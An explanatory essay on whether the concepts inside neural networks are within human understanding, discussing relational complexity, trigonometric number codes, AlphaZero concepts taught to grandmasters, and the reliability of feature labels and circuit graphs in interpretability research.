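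Several tests support this account. The weights that convert the 512 units into scores for the 113 answers lie almost entirely in ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each frequency. When Nanda and colleagues kept only the part of the activations along these directions, the network's loss, a measure of error, fell by half. Removing only that part raised the loss from about 0.0000002 to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from rating all 113 answers equally likely. Removing any of the five frequencies from the network's output also raised the loss significantly, while removing all the other frequencies lowered it by 70%.

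The code for the answer spans ten dimensions in a 512-unit layer of a network of width 128. The relation has three variables: the two numbers and their sum modulo 113. Its table has 12,769 true rows out of 1,442,897 possible ones. Any two columns contain every possible pair of values, so rejoining the two-column tables restores every false row. The effective complexity is therefore three. A person can do the same addition without trigonometry, by adding the numbers and subtracting 113 if the total is 113 or more.

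Other codes are possible for this relation. According to *Clustering and Alignment* (2024), later researchers found that networks trained on modular addition also arrange numbers in circles but may use a different algorithm. They named it "Pizza" to distinguish it from the "Clock" algorithm, which adds angles.

| Concept | Width | Dimension of the concept's own code | Arity | Interaction order |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
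| "Dog", applied to a thing | 4,096 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Parity of four bits | 4 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Weighted sum of 1,000 inputs | 1,000 | 1 | 1,001 | 1 |
| Addition modulo 113 | 128 | 10 | 3 | 2 |

The first row gives the width of Llama-3.1-8B and the dimension of one category's direction. Three of the concepts have codes of the same dimension, but their arities range from 1 to 1,001. Modular addition has the highest-dimensional code and the second-lowest arity.

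### Number codes in language models

Nanda and colleagues trained their network only on modular addition. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found a related code in three language models trained on ordinary text (GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B). These models represent a number by its position along a line and on four circles, with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. A line combined with one circle makes a helix, so Kantamneni and Tegmark call the whole shape a generalised helix.

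"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" models GPT-J's representation of a whole number with nine functions of that number, one linear and a cosine and sine for each of the periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. The sine with period 2 is zero for every whole number, so the code spans at most eight dimensions of GPT-J's 4,096-dimensional activation space. The relation *a* + *b* = *c* has three variables, as does addition modulo 113.

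To check that GPT-J uses this code, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave it a sum with the wrong first number and replaced that number's activation with one rebuilt from the helix for the correct number. This raised the model's score for the correct answer by 7.21, compared with 8.34 when they copied the whole activation and 6.13 when they used the nine principal axes. The helix did less well than the principal axes at multiplying a number by 1.5, so the models probably encode something about numbers that the helix leaves out. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate how the models combine the helices for *a* and *b*, although they suspect that the models use the same trigonometric identities as Nanda's network. It is therefore hard to tell from the shape of the code whether language models add by an algorithm or by a collection of rules of thumb, a dispute that *Addition in Four Movements* (2025)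 describes.

Later research gives a reason for caution about such inferences. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "what month is six months after August?" They found that the model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and then converts 14 into February. It does not get the answer by moving six places around a circle, even though it represents months on one, as it does weekdays.

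Feucht and colleagues tested this by copying part of the model's activations from one question to another. When they copied the result of "six months after August" into an ordinary addition problem, the model tended to answer 14, or sometimes 114. Across such tests, it gave the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, more than 60% of the time. Copying the result of 6 + 8 into a question about months tended to produce "February". The circle of months was also missing from the layer and position where the model combined the month with the number, and appeared at that position only several layers later.

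The whole question relates three variables: the starting month, the number of months and the final month. The model answers it in two stages, an addition with three variables and a conversion with two. Its circular code for months does not show these stages, so a researcher who looked only at the circle would probably have guessed the wrong rule.

A periodic code may not make the corresponding property easy to read. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found strong patterns with periods 2, 5 and 10 in the number codes of every language model they examined, and also in a plain count of how often each number appears in text. They then trained several kinds of network on the same data and tested whether a linear probe could read a number's remainder after division by 10. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, the probe scored 85 for a transformer but stayed at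 chance for an LSTM, an older type of network, even though the LSTM had the stronger pattern with period 10. In the LSTM, numbers with the same remainder varied so much in other ways that the groups overlapped.

### Why a concept's arity is hard to fix

The arities in the table depend on the choice of variables. The parity of four bits relates five variables if they are the four bits and the answer, but only two if they are the number of ones and the answer. The small network for parity uses the shorter description, since all four of its units depend only on the sum *s*. But this description moves the complexity into an earlier step, because finding *s* requires all four bits, just as giving an event its own name required knowing the player, the game and the place.

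Effective complexity also depends on which values the inputs can take. Suppose a weighted sum has three inputs that can only be 0 or 1, with weights 1, 2 and 4. The total is 5 only when the first and third inputs are 1 and the second is 0. Because every total identifies all three inputs, three tables that each pair the total with one input contain all the information, and the effective complexity is two. It is still two with 1,000 inputs if the weights keep doubling. If the inputs could be any numbers, we could infer almost nothing about them from a total of 5, and the relation would be irreducible.

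Researchers who start from a network's activations face a further difficulty, because they see coordinates rather than variables. In Nanda's network, the formula for cos(*ω*(*a* + *b*)) relates five quantities, with two cosines and two sines on one side and a cosine on the other. The cosine and sine of the same angle cannot vary independently, so they are two coordinates of one variable. Someone who did not know where the quantities came from might count five variables at a single frequency, and more across all five frequencies. To get the correct count of three, they would have to discover that all the coordinates for *a* depend on one number.

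A reduction also helps only people who know it. Someone who knows that two of three voters must agree can stop after finding two votes that match, while someone who doesn't might compare all three votes with the outcome.

A concept's relational complexity also depends on whether one counts the variables in its use or in the rule behind it. A driver can use a speedometer reading as one variable, while the definition of velocity relates three. Similarly, "Fido is a dog" is a unary statement, but the rule by which a network recognises a dog in a photograph may relate thousands of pixels. A researcher who connects the network's "dog" direction to a prediction such as "this animal will bark" is relating two variables, however many the rule behind the direction relates.

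The right count depends on what a person needs to know. Looking at the bulb is enough to tell whether the staircase light is on, but predicting this from the switches requires knowing the positions of all four.

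## The argument that thousands of dimensions put a concept out of human reach

A short argument seems to show that people can never understand what a neural network has learned, whatever the concept:

1. A network holds its concepts in thousands of dimensions.
2. People can hold only about four dimensions in mind at once.
3. Therefore people cannot grasp a network's concepts.

The first premise is about the number of coordinates in a model's code for a concept, and it is true of Kimi K3, whose layers have a width of 7,168. The second is about the number of variables a person can relate at once, which experiments put at about four. The conclusion follows only if every coordinate in a code adds a variable to the concept, which is false. For example, a model's code for Paris has thousands of coordinates, but "Paris is north of Madrid" relates only two places.

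The argument still lacks support if "dimension" has the same meaning in both premises. If it means a coordinate, there is no evidence that people are limited to four, because the experiments behind that number counted the variables in a task and did not measure neural codes. If it means a variable, there is no evidence that the concept has thousands, because we cannot tell from a layer's width how many variables its concepts relate.

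### More careful arguments from dimension to opacity

Researchers who link high dimensionality with opacity tend to make narrower claims. In *How the machine "thinks"* (2016), the sociologist Jenna Burrell gives three reasons why people may not understand an algorithm. Its owner may keep it secret, people may lack the technical training to read it, or the way machine learning optimises in high dimensions may not match the way people reason and look for meaning.

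Burrell focuses largely on the number of inputs, such as the words a spam filter uses. These are variables, so she does not confuse the coordinates of a code with the arguments of a relation. She does not establish how much the inputs interact. If they do not interact, as in a weighted sum, a person can examine even 1,000 of them one at a time.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) come closer to the argument's conclusion in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, where they suggest that AI systems may represent concepts outside human knowledge. They studied AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. They compare searching for a new concept to looking for a needle in a haystack, because the space of possible internal representations is so vast.

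Thousands of dimensions do make a concept hard to find. One of AlphaZero's layers has 16,384 coordinates, so even a concept that used only two of them could use any of about 134 million pairs. But a concept that is hard to find may be easy to understand once someone has found it. Schut and colleagues went on to teach some of AlphaZero's concepts to people.

### Wide codes in brains

Brains also use high-dimensional codes, and people can grasp their own concepts, so a high-dimensional code isn't enough to put a concept out of human reach. In the best-known measurement of such a code, Stringer and colleagues (2019) recorded about 10,000 neurons in the primary visual cortex, the first stage of visual processing in the cortex, while mice looked at pictures. They showed each picture at least twice and counted only the variation in activity that recurred, to exclude noise.

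*Exploring neural manifolds across a wide range of intrinsic dimensions*, a later analysis of the same recordings, gives the resulting linear dimension as about 30 for sets of 32 pictures and about 1,000 for a set of 2,800. Because the dimension grew with the number of pictures, the figure of 1,000 may reflect the size of the set as much as the brain. It is better evidence of how many dimensions the code can use than of how many it has.

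The variance along the principal axes also followed a power law with an exponent close to 1, so the second axis had roughly half the variance of the first, the third had roughly a third, and so on. *The fractal brain*, a review, interprets this as a smooth code that balances efficiency against redundancy. If the pattern held exactly over 2,800 axes, the first 40 would carry half the variance, and the participation ratio would be about 44. The same code can therefore have an effective dimension of a few dozen and a span in the thousands, both far above four.

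*Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* reports a similar power law in macaques, though from only 166 neurons. All of this evidence comes from animals and concerns an early stage of vision. It shows that a brain can use a high-dimensional code for pictures, but it does not measure the code for any human concept.

The codes that guide human behaviour could have fewer dimensions. According to *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex*, some researchers argue that the code for natural images loses dimensions at each stage of visual processing, until activity lies in a low-dimensional subspace that drives behaviour. The paper replies that earlier studies described only the directions with the highest variance, and that understanding the whole code requires looking beyond them. Even a low-dimensional final code would support the argument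 only if it had about four dimensions.

People can learn one another's concepts without knowing the neural codes behind them. A child learns "dog" from a parent by seeing dogs and hearing the word, and neither knows anything about the other's neurons. A defender of the argument might object that having a concept is different from understanding somebody else's, because people use their own neural codes without ever reading them, while a researcher studies a network's code from outside. But the child also learns the parent's concept from outside, and needs only examples or a description to do so.

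### The dimensions of human similarity judgements

Judgements of similarity suggest how many properties people can draw on with little effort. In an odd-one-out task, a person sees three objects and picks the one least like the others. Hebart and colleagues (2020) collected a large number of these choices for 1,854 kinds of object and found that 49 dimensions were enough to predict them well. In their model, each object has a weight on every dimension, and the similarity of objects *i* and *j* is

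*s*ᵢⱼ = *x*ᵢ₁*x*ⱼ₁ + *x*ᵢ₂*x*ⱼ₂ + … + *x*ᵢ₄₉*x*ⱼ₄₉,

where *x*ᵢ₁ is the weight of object *i* on the first dimension. The two most similar objects tend to stay together, and the third is the odd one out.

Researchers have since enlarged the collection. *Dynamic representation of multidimensional object properties in the human brain* used dimensions derived from 4.7 million judgements of the same 1,854 objects, which is less than half a percent of the roughly 1.06 billion possible triplets. Some of the dimensions are visual, such as how colourful an object is, and others concern use or context, such as whether an object has to do with childhood. *Core dimensions of human material perception* applied the method to 600 photographs of materials and obtained 36 dimensions from more than 1.8 million judgements.

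The model of Hebart and colleagues combines 147 weights, 49 for each of three objects, into three similarities. People presumably don't do this deliberately, and the 49 dimensions come from a model of their choices, so they may not correspond to separate quantities in anybody's head. Still, people's choices depend on dozens of properties, and they find the task easy. This does not contradict the theory of relational complexity, because Halford and colleagues exclude vision from their limit. The limit would apply to a person who had to explain a choice by relating all 49 properties.

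Du and colleagues (2025) gave the odd-one-out task to a language model and to a multimodal model, which takes in images as well as text. They fitted 66 dimensions to the models' choices and found that the dimensions were interpretable and grouped objects much as people do. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) reached a similar conclusion using a task in which language models inferred a concept from context. The models' representations predicted human judgements and matched patterns of brain activity.

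Models with thousands of coordinates per layer can therefore sort everyday objects much as people do. But the comparison covers only familiar things, and models trained on human text could easily have learned human categories from it. The comparison does not show whether people could learn a concept that a network had found on its own.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

AlphaZero is a better test because it never saw a human game. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) found that its activations nonetheless corresponded to many human chess concepts. Schut and colleagues looked for concepts that human players do not have.

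AlphaZero chooses moves by combining a neural network with a search through possible continuations. The search produces a preferred line of play and several inferior ones. Schut and colleagues assumed that AlphaZero prefers a line because some concept is more strongly present in it, and that a direction in activation space represents the concept. They then looked for the vector *v* that makes

‖*v*‖₁ as small as possible, subject to *v·z*⁺ₜ ≥ *v·z*⁻ₜ at every step *t*.

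Here *z*⁺ₜ is the activation after *t* moves of the preferred line, and *z*⁻ₜ is the activation after *t* moves of an inferior one. ‖*v*‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of *v*'s coordinates, and minimising it pushes most of them to zero. The method has to exclude the vector of all zeros, which meets every condition. For a plan meant to avoid something, such as losing a piece, the inequality is reversed.

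To decide which layers to search, Schut and colleagues compared the spans of activations for positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games. In the layer with 16,384 coordinates, the activations for AlphaZero's positions spanned 8,269 dimensions and those for the grandmasters' positions spanned 7,857. They treat the number of dimensions spanned as an informal proxy for the number of concepts, but the proxy is loose because of superposition and because even faint directions add to the span. The gap of 412 dimensions is a reason to look in this layer, but it does not mean that AlphaZero has 412 concepts people lack.

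Most of the vectors found this way were useless for teaching. Some represented familiar concepts and others applied to only one position, so Schut and colleagues filtered them twice. The first filter tested whether another network could learn the concept. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that seldom chose the same move as the final version in positions that illustrated the concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. It improved much more than it did when trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.

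The second filter tested for novelty. Schut and colleagues tried to rebuild each concept vector from *k* basis directions taken from human games, and then from *k* taken from AlphaZero's games:

novelty = min ‖*v* − Σ*β*ᵢ*u*ᵢ(human)‖² − min ‖*v* − Σ*γ*ᵢ*u*ᵢ(AlphaZero)‖².

The vectors *u*ᵢ are the basis directions, and the method chooses the weights *β*ᵢ and *γ*ᵢ to minimize each error. A positive score means AlphaZero's directions describe the concept better. The researchers kept a concept only if its score was positive for every value of *k* they tested, which removed 27.1% of those left after the first filter. Fewer than 2% of candidates passed both filters.

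Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn 13 of the surviving concepts. Each worked on a different set of three or four. They first solved about four puzzles per concept, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to the same puzzles, and finally solved new ones. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

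| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

The success rate rose from 25% to 47%. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. But scores rose for eight concepts, stayed level for three and fell for two. With changes that uneven, the standard error calculated across concepts in the usual way would be at least 0.3. The gain would still be unlikely to arise by chance, but it is less certain than the published standard error implies.

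It is also unclear what the grandmasters learned. Schut and colleagues describe no control group that studied other positions, although they made that comparison with the networks. The grandmasters may have learned only that AlphaZero's puzzles tend to have odd-looking answers. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but consider it less of a worry with players who routinely look for non-obvious moves. They call the study a proof of concept, which seems right.

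In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then brought it back. The detour takes an extra move, but the advanced pawn leaves Black's king exposed. White can later give up the queen for two lesser pieces and stand better, whereas the same sacrifice loses without the pawn move.

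This explanation relates only the pawn's position, the sacrifice and the result. Whether the sacrifice is good depends on the pawn, but this interaction is small enough for a person to follow. The activations behind AlphaZero's choice had thousands of coordinates, and the grandmasters never saw any of them.

Explaining one puzzle is easier than explaining the concept. Schut and colleagues say that their descriptions may not capture these concepts fully, and that it is not immediately clear what the puzzles for this concept have in common. The grandmaster who studied it got none of four puzzles right beforehand and two of four afterwards. So people may learn to use a concept, at least some of the time, before anyone can state it. The filters also favoured teachable concepts, so the results are weak evidence about the ones that Schut and colleagues discarded.

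Schut and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero plays differently from people because people have stronger prior ideas about which concepts apply in a position, and because AlphaZero attaches less importance to the value of the pieces. On this account, its unfamiliar concepts are often familiar ones in unusual combinations. Their explanation does not mention the width of its layers.

### Trained perception

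A better version of the argument starts from what the grandmasters already knew. They had spent most of their lives looking at chess positions, so a dozen examples could build on highly trained perception. A person who had never played chess would probably learn nothing from the same examples. For the networks, Schut and colleagues likewise started from a partly trained AlphaZero, because chess is too complex for a network to learn from the examples alone.

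A wide code may therefore be usable only by someone whose perception has adapted to that kind of material. People have adapted to faces, materials and everyday objects, and experts have adapted to chessboards or X-rays, but nobody has adapted to a list of 7,168 activations. Researchers can sometimes avoid this problem by showing people the inputs that activate a concept, as Schut and colleagues did with chess positions. That works less well if the inputs are also unfamiliar, as they might be for a network that predicts drug responses from thousands of laboratory measurements.

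This version of the argument depends on the learner's experience. AlphaZero's layer has 16,384 coordinates no matter who studies it, but a grandmaster is likely to learn from it and a beginner is not. The obstacle may also shrink with practice, though nobody can predict by how much.

### The burden of many separate terms

Without trained perception, people have to work from an explicit description, and a long description is hard to use even if its parts do not interact. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* with models that predicted New York apartment prices. Each model was a weighted sum of features. One used only floor area and number of bathrooms, and the other used those two and six more, such as maintenance fee and distance to the subway.

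In the first experiment, each of 1,250 people saw one of the two models, either with its weights visible or as a black box, or saw no model. Everyone saw all eight features of each apartment. Those with a model guessed what it would predict, then saw its prediction and estimated the price themselves.

People who saw the two-feature model with its weights guessed its predictions best. Those who saw the eight-feature model with its weights guessed worst, so seeing all eight weights was less helpful than seeing none. They also estimated the actual prices least accurately. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave much the same results. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had not planned this comparison, but it came out the same way both times.

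The two models gave the same predictions, to the nearest $100,000, for the ten ordinary apartments behind these comparisons. They also had the same constant and the same weights for area and bathrooms, so the six extra terms must have nearly cancelled out. People could have ignored those terms without losing anything, but they had no way of knowing this, and the extra terms hindered them.

Under the theory of relational complexity, both models would be equally complex, because a person can work out either by keeping a running total. The experiment suggests that the theory underestimates how hard a long sum is. But participants received a flat fee and may well have guessed instead of calculating. The result shows what people ordinarily do with eight weights, though a patient person with a calculator could have reproduced either model exactly.

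Seeing the weights also made people worse at noticing certain mistakes. Both models added $350,000 for every bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so they overpriced an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. To spot the error, people had to consider the two numbers together, which the models did not do. People who could see the weights stayed closer to the inflated prediction than people who could not.

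Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that people overlooked the odd layout because the display had overloaded them. In a later experiment, they added a note that the apartment was unusual, and the difference between the groups essentially disappeared. In another, people estimated every price themselves before they saw the model, and those who saw the weights corrected its mistakes better than in the first two experiments. People could evidently understand why an apartment with three bathrooms and one bedroom was odd once they noticed it, and much of the burden came from how the researchers presented the information.

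### What remains of the argument

None of these repairs justifies inferring thousands of variables from thousands of coordinates, but they do identify real obstacles. Width makes concepts harder to find, and reading a wide code one coordinate at a time is hopeless. If a network's inputs mean nothing to people and nobody has found a short description of its concept, that concept may well be out of reach for now. It must remain out of reach only if no workable description exists, and one cannot infer that from the width of a layer or the span of its activations.

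For a particular concept, testing people directly is better. In the drug example, researchers could show doctors some patients who score high on the network's direction and some who score low, then ask the doctors to classify new patients. A second group of doctors would study randomly chosen patients, a comparison that the grandmaster study lacked. If only the first group improved, those doctors would have learned to recognise the concept. Researchers would need a separate test to find out whether the doctors could also explain why it predicts a response.

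## The argument that a single direction or a short label puts a concept within reach

A wide code doesn't put a concept beyond human understanding, and a compact one doesn't bring it within reach. The argument that it does runs as follows:

1. A network represents a concept as a single direction in activation space.
2. The direction has a short label, such as "high risk".
3. Therefore a person who knows the label grasps the concept.

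Many concepts seem to correspond to single directions, and language models can write short labels for millions of features. But the projection onto a direction is a value, and the label names that value. The rule that determines the value may relate many variables. For example, a single coordinate can represent the parity of a string of bits, but the parity depends on every bit.

### An invented loan example

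Suppose a bank trains a network to predict which borrowers will fail to repay, and a researcher finds a direction that she labels "high risk". (The bank, the network and the rule are all invented.) The projection of an applicant's activation onto this direction is either 10 or 90. Five attributes, each with two possible values, determine which:

- the currency of the loan (pounds or euros)
- the currency of the applicant's income (pounds or euros)
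- the monthly payments (small or large compared with income)
- the term of the loan (short or long)
- the applicant's savings (ample or thin)

The reading is 90 if the two currencies differ, the payments are large, the term is long and the savings are small, and 10 otherwise. The idea is that people who earn pounds and owe euros lose money when the euro rises, but can usually cope unless they have large payments for many years and little savings.

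The bank can use the reading without knowing any of this. It rejects everyone above 50, and for that purpose risk is one variable. The label is much less useful to an applicant who asks what would happen if her circumstances changed. Here are the readings for applicants with large payments and a long term:

| Loan | Income | Reading, thin savings | Reading, ample savings |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| pounds | pounds | 10 | 10 |
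| euros | pounds | 90 | 10 |
| pounds | euros | 90 | 10 |
| euros | euros | 10 | 10 |

When the applicant has thin savings and both currencies are pounds, switching only one currency raises the reading from 10 to 90, but switching both leaves it at 10. Someone who knew only the label and the results of the single switches would probably expect switching both to be at least as risky. Conversely, if she has ample savings and a loan in pounds, neither switching the loan to euros nor running down her savings changes the reading, but doing both raises it to 90.

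The direction has one dimension, but the interaction order is five and the effective complexity is six, counting the reading. As with parity, smaller tables cannot rule out every false row. For example, the row "euros, pounds, large, long, thin, 10" is false, but changing any one of its entries makes it true.

### Predicting when a feature is active

In a real network the label may also be wrong. Researchers usually have one language model write the label after reading the texts that activate a feature most strongly. To check the label, they have a second model use it to predict the feature's activity on other texts. In simulation scoring, which *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) describes, the second model predicts the activation at every token on a scale from 1 to 10. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.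 Detection scoring is simpler because the second model judges only whether the feature is active in a text.

A scorer can do well on these tests without using the label. OpenAI's simulation benchmark lists each neuron's most strongly activating texts first. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) reports that a rule predicting activity on the first five texts reaches a correlation of 0.227, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4 using the labels. Chen chose this comparison after the fact, but it shows how much the order of the texts can contribute to a score.

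Chen then used stretches of ordinary text cut at random points, where the best shortcut of this kind scored only 0.015. Across 49 features, one scoring model reached a correlation of 0.331 with the correct labels and 0.013 with shuffled ones. The labels therefore carry information about when a feature is active, but a correlation of 0.331 accounts for only about 11% of the variation in activity.

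A good detection score also doesn't mean that a label picks out one feature. If ten features are all active on legal text, the label "legal text" can score well for each of them without distinguishing between them. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) proves that detection scores can't reveal this problem, and argues that selecting labels by these scores favours generic ones. *FADE* (2025) gives an example of a label that scored 0.77 in another group's evaluation but had very low purity, meaning that unrelated texts also activated the feature strongly.

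A label can seem convincing even when no concept lies behind it. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, describes a 2021 study by Bolukbasi and colleagues of BERT, an early language model. People in the study looked at the sentences that most strongly activated a single coordinate. They confidently gave it three incompatible descriptions, one for each of three collections of text. Random directions produced apparent patterns about as often as coordinates did. The review also describes a 2026 comparison by Korznikov and colleagues, in which sparse autoencoders with random, untrained directions did nearly as well as trained ones on several automated scores. A plausible label with a good score is therefore weak evidence that the network uses the concept.

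Tests with people are rarer because they take so long. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes a study in which people explained image features and predicted their activity. The study covered only two features, one for leafless branches and one for bodies of water, and still took participants 25 minutes on average.

*Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested whether descriptions of features help people distinguish text a model produced early in training from text it produced later. The study collected 277 responses from 32 people. It tested 18 hypotheses about what had changed, and most of those derived from sparse autoencoder features improved people's accuracy. One hypothesis, about diplomacy in foreign languages, lowered accuracy by 28%, partly because several of the text samples contained no example of the behaviour.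 People also had trouble distinguishing some of the subtler features in short passages.

### Predicting what a feature does

The texts that activate a feature may not show how it affects the model's output. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan et al., 2025) describes a feature that is active mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance. Amplifying it shifted the model's output towards war. Either observation alone would be misleading, but together they suggest that the feature promotes the idea of war in business and social settings, as in "trade war" or "bidding war".

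They therefore scored each label in two ways. For the input test, a language model used the label to write five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The label passed if the first five produced a higher average activation. For the output test, they fixed the feature at a high value while the model continued prompts such as "I think", then did the same for two random features. A language model then had to pick which of the three sets of text matched the label, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

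For sparse autoencoder features from the running vector of Gemma 2 2B, labels based on activating texts passed the input test about 57% of the time and the output test 49% of the time. Labels based on the words a feature makes more likely did better on the output test, at 55% to 57%. Combining both kinds of evidence raised the input score to 67% and the output score to over 60%, but about a third of the labels still failed each test. The tests are also lenient, because a judge can match a label to the right text by general topic without knowing how strong the effect is or what else it depends on.

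Gur-Arieh and colleagues also compared labels from activating texts with labels from promoted words for 100 features, using only labels that had passed both tests. The two labels were similar for 41% of features. For 23% they described different aspects that made sense together, for another 23% the promoted words suggested a broader concept, and for 13% they had no clear connection.

Better labels can make features more useful for controlling a model. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) chose labels with a different method from that of a widely used public collection, and found that the labelled features had a surprisingly strong causal effect on the model's predictions. Controlling the model through these features worked about as well as LoRA, a standard way to adjust a model by training a small set of extra weights. This is good evidence that labels can support control, but it doesn't show whether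 people with the labels could predict how features combine.

### How many features an explanation needs

A model's output depends on many features, so explaining it takes more than one good label. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) measured how large such explanations are. They trained a network similar to a sparse autoencoder to replace part of a model's computation, then graphed how its features influence one another on a single prompt. Each node in the graph is an active feature, a token, a possible output or an error that the features leave unexplained, and each edge records how much one node contributes to another.

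In Claude 3.5 Haiku, an average of 235 features were active on each token. Even a short prompt could produce millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues removed the least influential nodes and edges. They could usually discard nine-tenths of the nodes while losing about 20% of the explanation. The pruned graphs often still had hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. They compared four versions of the graph for one prompt, which asked for an acronym. Completeness is the share, from 0 to 1, of the important influences that come from the remaining features rather than from errors or deleted nodes.

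| Nodes kept | Completeness |
|---:|---:|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

Even the smallest graph has far more nodes than the four or so variables that people can relate at once. But counting nodes probably overstates the relational complexity, because several features often play the same role. In another acronym prompt, three features for the word "digital" mattered only because the word starts with D, so the researchers grouped them by hand. The edges into a feature also add up, apart from a threshold, so a person can examine them one at a time, like the terms of a weighted sum.

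They add up partly because the method leaves out some of the interactions by taking the model's attention patterns as given. Those patterns determine what information each token receives from earlier ones. When Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku to choose the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer "B" back to a feature that marks the correct option, but it did not show how the model had worked out that 1945 was correct.

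Where the method works, a few labels can be enough to predict a change. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), Haiku completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph suggested that the model goes from Dallas to Texas to Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento", as anyone who knew the labels and the two steps could have predicted.

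Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successes capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Anthropic estimated that understanding these circuits takes a few hours, for prompts of only tens of words. The people who built the tools therefore still had far to go from a list of labelled features to an explanation. These figures describe one method in early 2025 and don't set a limit on what researchers will eventually manage.

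Part of the difficulty was that a label could be wrong. Ameisen and colleagues at first took one feature to mean that a sum ends in 5, because of the numbers that followed it in the example texts. It was actually active when one number ended in 6 and the other in 9. Someone relying on the first label would wrongly expect the feature to be active on 17 + 28. The researchers could correct this mistake by testing every sum of two numbers below 100, but no such complete test exists for features that concern, say, whether to refuse a request.

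### Curves and two-dimensional plots

Low intrinsic dimension, like a short label, can make a concept seem easier to understand than it is. Knowing that Claude 3.5 Haiku represents the character count along a one-dimensional curve does not explain how the model uses the count, and knowing that Llama-3.1-8B represents months on a circle does not explain how it adds them.

A two-dimensional plot can mislead for a similar reason. If the bank's researcher plotted her network's activations, the risky applicants might form one cluster and everyone else another. But the axes would be directions in activation space, so the plot would not show which attributes put an applicant in the risky cluster.

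A plot can show the rule if its axes are the variables. Ameisen and colleagues tested 10,000 sums and plotted each feature's activity on a grid, with the first number along one axis and the second along the other. A diagonal stripe means the feature depends on the total, and a regular grid of spots means it depends on remainders, such as the final digits. Within this set of sums, the plot completely describes when the feature is active, because only the two numbers vary. The loan rule would need eight such plots, one for each combination of payments, term and savings, and every further yes-or-no attribute would double the number of plots.

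A low-dimensional description may also leave out part of how a model represents a concept. The generalised helix describes numbers by their size and a few periodic functions. Ameisen and colleagues found that some of the important features in their addition graphs respond to numbers that start with particular digits, a pattern that such functions cannot describe. They suggest this is consistent with the helix being an approximation.

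### Labels that people can unpack

Experts often use short labels for complicated relations. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) point out in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that chess grandmasters' discussions would be long-winded without terms like "fork" and "pin". In a fork, one piece attacks two others at once. Unlike someone who has only heard the word, a player who knows this can treat a fork as a single item while planning, much as a driver treats velocity, and can also work out what happens if one of the attacked pieces moves away.

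This suggests a better version of the argument, which is that a label puts a concept within reach of people who already know the relation behind it or can learn it. People often don't need to work out the relation behind a label to use it. The bank can reject applicants, and a researcher can make a model talk more about war, using only a reliable reading and a name for it.

The loan rule is also easier to understand than its effective complexity of six suggests. A loan officer who knows the rule can call an applicant "mismatched" if the two currencies differ, and "exposed" if the applicant has large payments, a long term and low savings. An applicant is high risk if both labels apply. The officer never has to relate more than four variables at once, counting the outcome of each step, and can easily see that switching both currencies leaves an applicant's risk unchanged.

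The rule and a good way of dividing it helped the officer, and the label "high risk" supplied neither. Not every rule divides so well. Five yes-or-no attributes allow about 4.3 billion yes-or-no rules, and fewer than one in 500 of these have a group of two, three or four attributes that a single yes-or-no summary can replace. Rules that a network learns from real data are presumably more orderly than rules chosen at random, but how much more depends on the network and its data.

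### New words for model concepts

People tend to read a familiar label in its ordinary sense. Most would take "high risk" to mean that low savings always raise the reading, but in the invented network low savings matter only in combination with other factors. Partly for this reason, Hewitt and colleagues propose giving model concepts new words. They mention a "sentiment neuron" that OpenAI found in 2017, whose activity tracked whether a text was positive or negative. A new word for it would remind researchers that the network's concept probably differs from the human one. They also argue that a successful word is precise enough to be informative but general enough to reuse, and that people can combine it with other words, as with "house" in "houseboat".

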